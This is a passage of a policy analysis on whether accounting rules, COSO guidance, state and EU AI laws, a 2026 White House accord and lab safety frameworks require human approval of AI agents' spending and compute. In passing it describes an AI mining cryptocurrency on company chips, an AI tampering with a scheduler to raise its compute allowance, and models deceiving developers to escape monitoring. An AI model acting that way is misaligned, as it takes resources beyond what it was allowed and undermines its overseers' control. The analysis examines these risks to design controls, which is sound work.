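The rules for listed companies come closest to requiring human approval. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act requires these companies to have controls over whether management has authorised transactions. The Securities and Exchange Commission's rules under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also require management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting every year, and the chief executive and chief financial officer to sign certifications. At larger companies, an outside auditor also gives an opinion on that internal control.

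The Commission's definition of this control includes reasonable assurance of two things that matter for agents:

- The company spends money only as management and directors have authorised.
- The company prevents, or promptly detects, any unauthorised acquisition, use or disposal of its assets that could have a material effect on its financial statements.

A company's explicit duty is to have controls over whether spending is authorised. Management and directors are people, so people must authorise an agent's budget. This doesn't mean a person must approve each payment, because a card with a properly approved monthly limit is a general authorisation.

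The rule would still apply to some of the problems described earlier. The manager who copied one agent's card settings nineteen times created $1 million of spending power that only the board could authorise. This would be a weakness in the company's controls even if the agents never spent the money. The word "use" could also cover an AI system that mines cryptocurrency on the company's chips.

Materiality limits what the rule catches in practice. Auditors often start with about 5% of pre-tax profit when deciding what counts as material. For a company with a pre-tax profit of $400 million, that is $20 million, so a $1 million loss from faulty agents would fall well below the threshold. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act has no such threshold. It requires the level of assurance that would satisfy prudent officials managing their own affairs, which gives an auditor a reason to raise smaller problems.

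Neither set of rules covers a privately owned laboratory that doesn't file reports with the Commission. The rules also do little about authorised but foolish spending. If a shop's agent buys too many candles within its limit and the bookkeeper records the purchase correctly, the company has probably complied.

### COSO's guidance on generative AI

Listed companies have to judge their controls against a recognised framework. Most use the one published in 2013 by COSO, a body sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. In February 2026 COSO published *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, which applies the framework's 17 principles to eight kinds of AI use. These include automated transaction processing, such as matching invoices to purchase orders, and agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little human input.

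COSO recommends that people check an AI system's work in proportion to the risk. A person might check a sample of the work for a low-risk use and redo all of it for a high-risk one. Each system should have a named owner, and the person who configures it should not also approve or review its output.

One example in the guidance is an agent that matches accounting records and enters the results in the ledger. It may do this without human review only when its confidence in a match exceeds a tested threshold and the match breaks no policy. A person reviews the rest. More than one person must approve any change to the threshold, and staff then check a sample of the results to confirm that they are still accurate.

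That last rule protects against what COSO calls "threshold creep". Suppose an agent handles 1,000 invoices a month and passes the 200 it is less than 95% confident about to a person. If somebody lowers the threshold to 85%, the person might see only 50. A person would no longer review the other 150, even though the company hadn't changed its written approval policy.

The guidance also covers managers who approve a ledger entry using only the AI system's output, such as an agent's summary. The company is then relying on the system as part of the control, so it needs stronger evidence that the system works, including records of its instructions, settings and model version. It needs less evidence if a person independently repeats the match, for all the items or for a sample.

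But recording a transaction in the ledger is different from making the payment. The guidance sets no spending ceiling and does not require a person to release payments. It deliberately leaves out the ordinary segregation of duties in accounting systems, which existing guidance already covers. A company that followed only the AI guidance could therefore have no controls over how an agent pays invoices, even if its controls over how the agent records them were excellent.

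COSO's guidance isn't law, and a company faces no penalty just for ignoring it. The accounting firm Deloitte says in *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) that the guidance works best as an extension of the 2013 framework, "not as a prescriptive rulebook". Deloitte advises companies to set the level of review, approval and segregation of duties separately for each use of AI. The guidance could still matter legally, because an auditor may use it when deciding whether a listed company's controls meet the binding rules.

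### AI laws in Europe, Illinois and New York

AI-specific laws deal more with dangerous models than with money. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the US law firm Cooley, groups parts of the EU AI Act with the California and New York laws, which generally require developers to assess AI risks and disclose how they manage them.

The EU Act will also require human oversight of "high-risk" uses once those rules take effect. These uses include assessing whether a person is creditworthy but not making a company's ordinary purchases, so buying monitors would not by itself make an agent high-risk. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the Act generally requires two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no similar rule for payments.

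Illinois became the third US state to regulate large AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. It was the first to require an annual independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits start in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York's RAISE Act also takes effect in January 2027. It lets a new state office make rules, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

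The two laws are similar. Money and compute appear in both the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed text that preceded the signed law, and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Neither text limits what an AI system may spend:

| Figure | What the laws use it for |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ computing operations in training | To define a "frontier" model |
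| More than $500 million in revenue the previous year | To decide which developers have the heaviest duties |
| More than $1 billion of damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from one incident | To define a "catastrophic" risk |
| Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | To set the maximum fine |

If a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, reaching the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes about 28 million chip-hours, or $83 million at $3 per chip-hour. An AI research system that used 20,000 chip-hours without permission would have used less than a thousandth of that. However, the count includes a model's original training as well as the developer's later changes to it, so a small run that adjusts an existing frontier model produces another frontier model.

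Neither text requires anyone to approve that run. Large developers must, however, publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework might have to cover an AI system that raised its own compute allowance by tampering with the scheduler, but only if the developer thought the tampering could contribute to a catastrophe. A duty to control the allowance can be inferred only in that extreme case.

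The Illinois audit has to assess the developer's "internal controls", which in context means controls over whether the company follows the Act and its safety framework, not accounting controls. An auditor could review a laboratory's framework in detail without looking at who approves its cloud contracts.

The reporting rules have a similar gap. Both texts require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An incident like ROME's cryptocurrency mining probably wouldn't qualify. It involved unauthorised use of compute, but the paper describing it reported no injuries, billion-dollar loss or deception of this kind.

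A laboratory could bind itself to a spending rule by adding the rule to its published framework, because both laws allow fines for breaking that framework. For example, it could promise that a named person will approve every training run for a successor model. If it broke the promise, the state's attorney general could seek a fine. The company could later remove the promise, but would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. Laboratories have little reason to do this, since each new promise adds legal risk. A $1 million fine would also be small, at most 0.2% of a covered company's revenue.

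### The White House accord and new proposals

In September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary safety accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
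3. An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three.

A listed company checks its accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But the accord applies this structure to model safety instead of money. The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) list cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to monitor, but don't mention spending, compute or acquiring resources.

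The accord's signatories agreed to make sure their models don't access technical systems "in unintended ways". This could cover a model that breaks into a cloud account to get more compute, but probably not one that buys compute with a card the company gave it. The accord also sets no common testing method, so two auditors could examine quite different things.

The White House's SI Force (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI) has since given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The accord is still voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Hiring an auditor wouldn't create a spending control unless somebody asked the auditor to check for one.

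Congress may go further. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills, called SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER, that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would also require approval before a company could release an advanced model. If approval applied only to releases, it would come too late to prevent a self-funding loop inside a laboratory, where an AI system might use the company's compute for months before being released.

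Anthropic has shared a draft AI safety bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would require safety tests, published plans and regular outside reviews. The government could ask a judge to halt a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophic harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The summary includes no rule on spending. The government could presumably act against a self-funding loop only if it amounted to an escape that posed such a risk.

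Any federal law could take a while. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support for AI safety rules in both parties, but says divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. States may act sooner. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in the November elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

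### What AI laboratories require of themselves

In their safety frameworks, AI laboratories set out what they will do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, came closest to describing a self-funding loop. One of its warning levels was for a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The planned response was stronger security and limits on the model's release, and it included no rule about payments. By the September 2025 version, Google DeepMind had dropped that level and was tracking whether AI could greatly speed up or automate AI research.

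OpenAI's April 2025 framework also tracked AI self-improvement, and listed a model's ability to replicate itself and acquire resources as a subject for further research. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company.

All three measured what a model could do, not what it was authorized to spend. None of these versions appears to include a rule on who must approve a model's purchases or use of compute, but laboratories revise these documents often.

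The companies have also published rules for how their models should behave. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* forbid its models from pursuing unauthorised goals, such as accumulating compute and other resources. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model not to seek or keep power in unauthorised ways.

These rules apply directly to an agent that buys compute for its own purposes, but they aren't an approval gate. If a company tells an agent to buy whatever compute it needs, the purchases are authorised and the rules don't prevent them. Like a spending limit written into an agent's instructions, the rules also work only if the model follows them.

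Some products go further than the general documents. OpenAI trained Operator, a web-browsing agent it released in January 2025, to ask the user for approval before completing a purchase. OpenAI chose this approval step for one product and was free to change it.

### Whether a specific rule is needed

The case against a new law is fairly strong for ordinary purchases. A company that gives an agent too large a budget loses its own money, so it already has a good reason to be careful. Listed companies must also have controls over authorisation, whether a person or an agent does the buying. A law that named cards and bank transfers might miss new ways for agents to pay, which a general rule can cover.

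A badly designed rule could make control worse. If a law required a person to approve every payment by an agent, a busy company would probably hire someone to click "approve". The company would comply with the law but review very little. Guidance like COSO's lets the company concentrate on the riskiest requests.

These arguments work less well for an AI laboratory whose system can improve itself. Besides the risk to the laboratory's money, a more capable system that nobody had approved could harm people outside the company. The laboratory may also profit from relaxing its controls, at least in the short term. Even if the laboratory is a listed company, its managers can satisfy the financial rules by approving one large compute budget.

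A narrow rule could deal with this without covering routine purchases. It could require a named person to approve four decisions at the largest AI developers: raising an AI system's compute allowance, signing a new compute contract, giving the system access to revenue, and training its successor. If a laboratory made 100 such decisions a year and spent two hours on each, they would take 200 hours, about a tenth of one full-time job.

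The main difficulty would be defining a successor. A laboratory could describe a new version as a minor update, or split one training run into several smaller ones. An auditor would need the scheduler's records as well as the signed approvals, and the Illinois audit could provide access to them if the law listed compute among the things to check. Lawmakers would also be acting before anyone had published a confirmed case of a self-funding loop. That is a good reason to keep the rule narrow but not much of a reason to wait, because the approvals would cost a large laboratory almost nothing.
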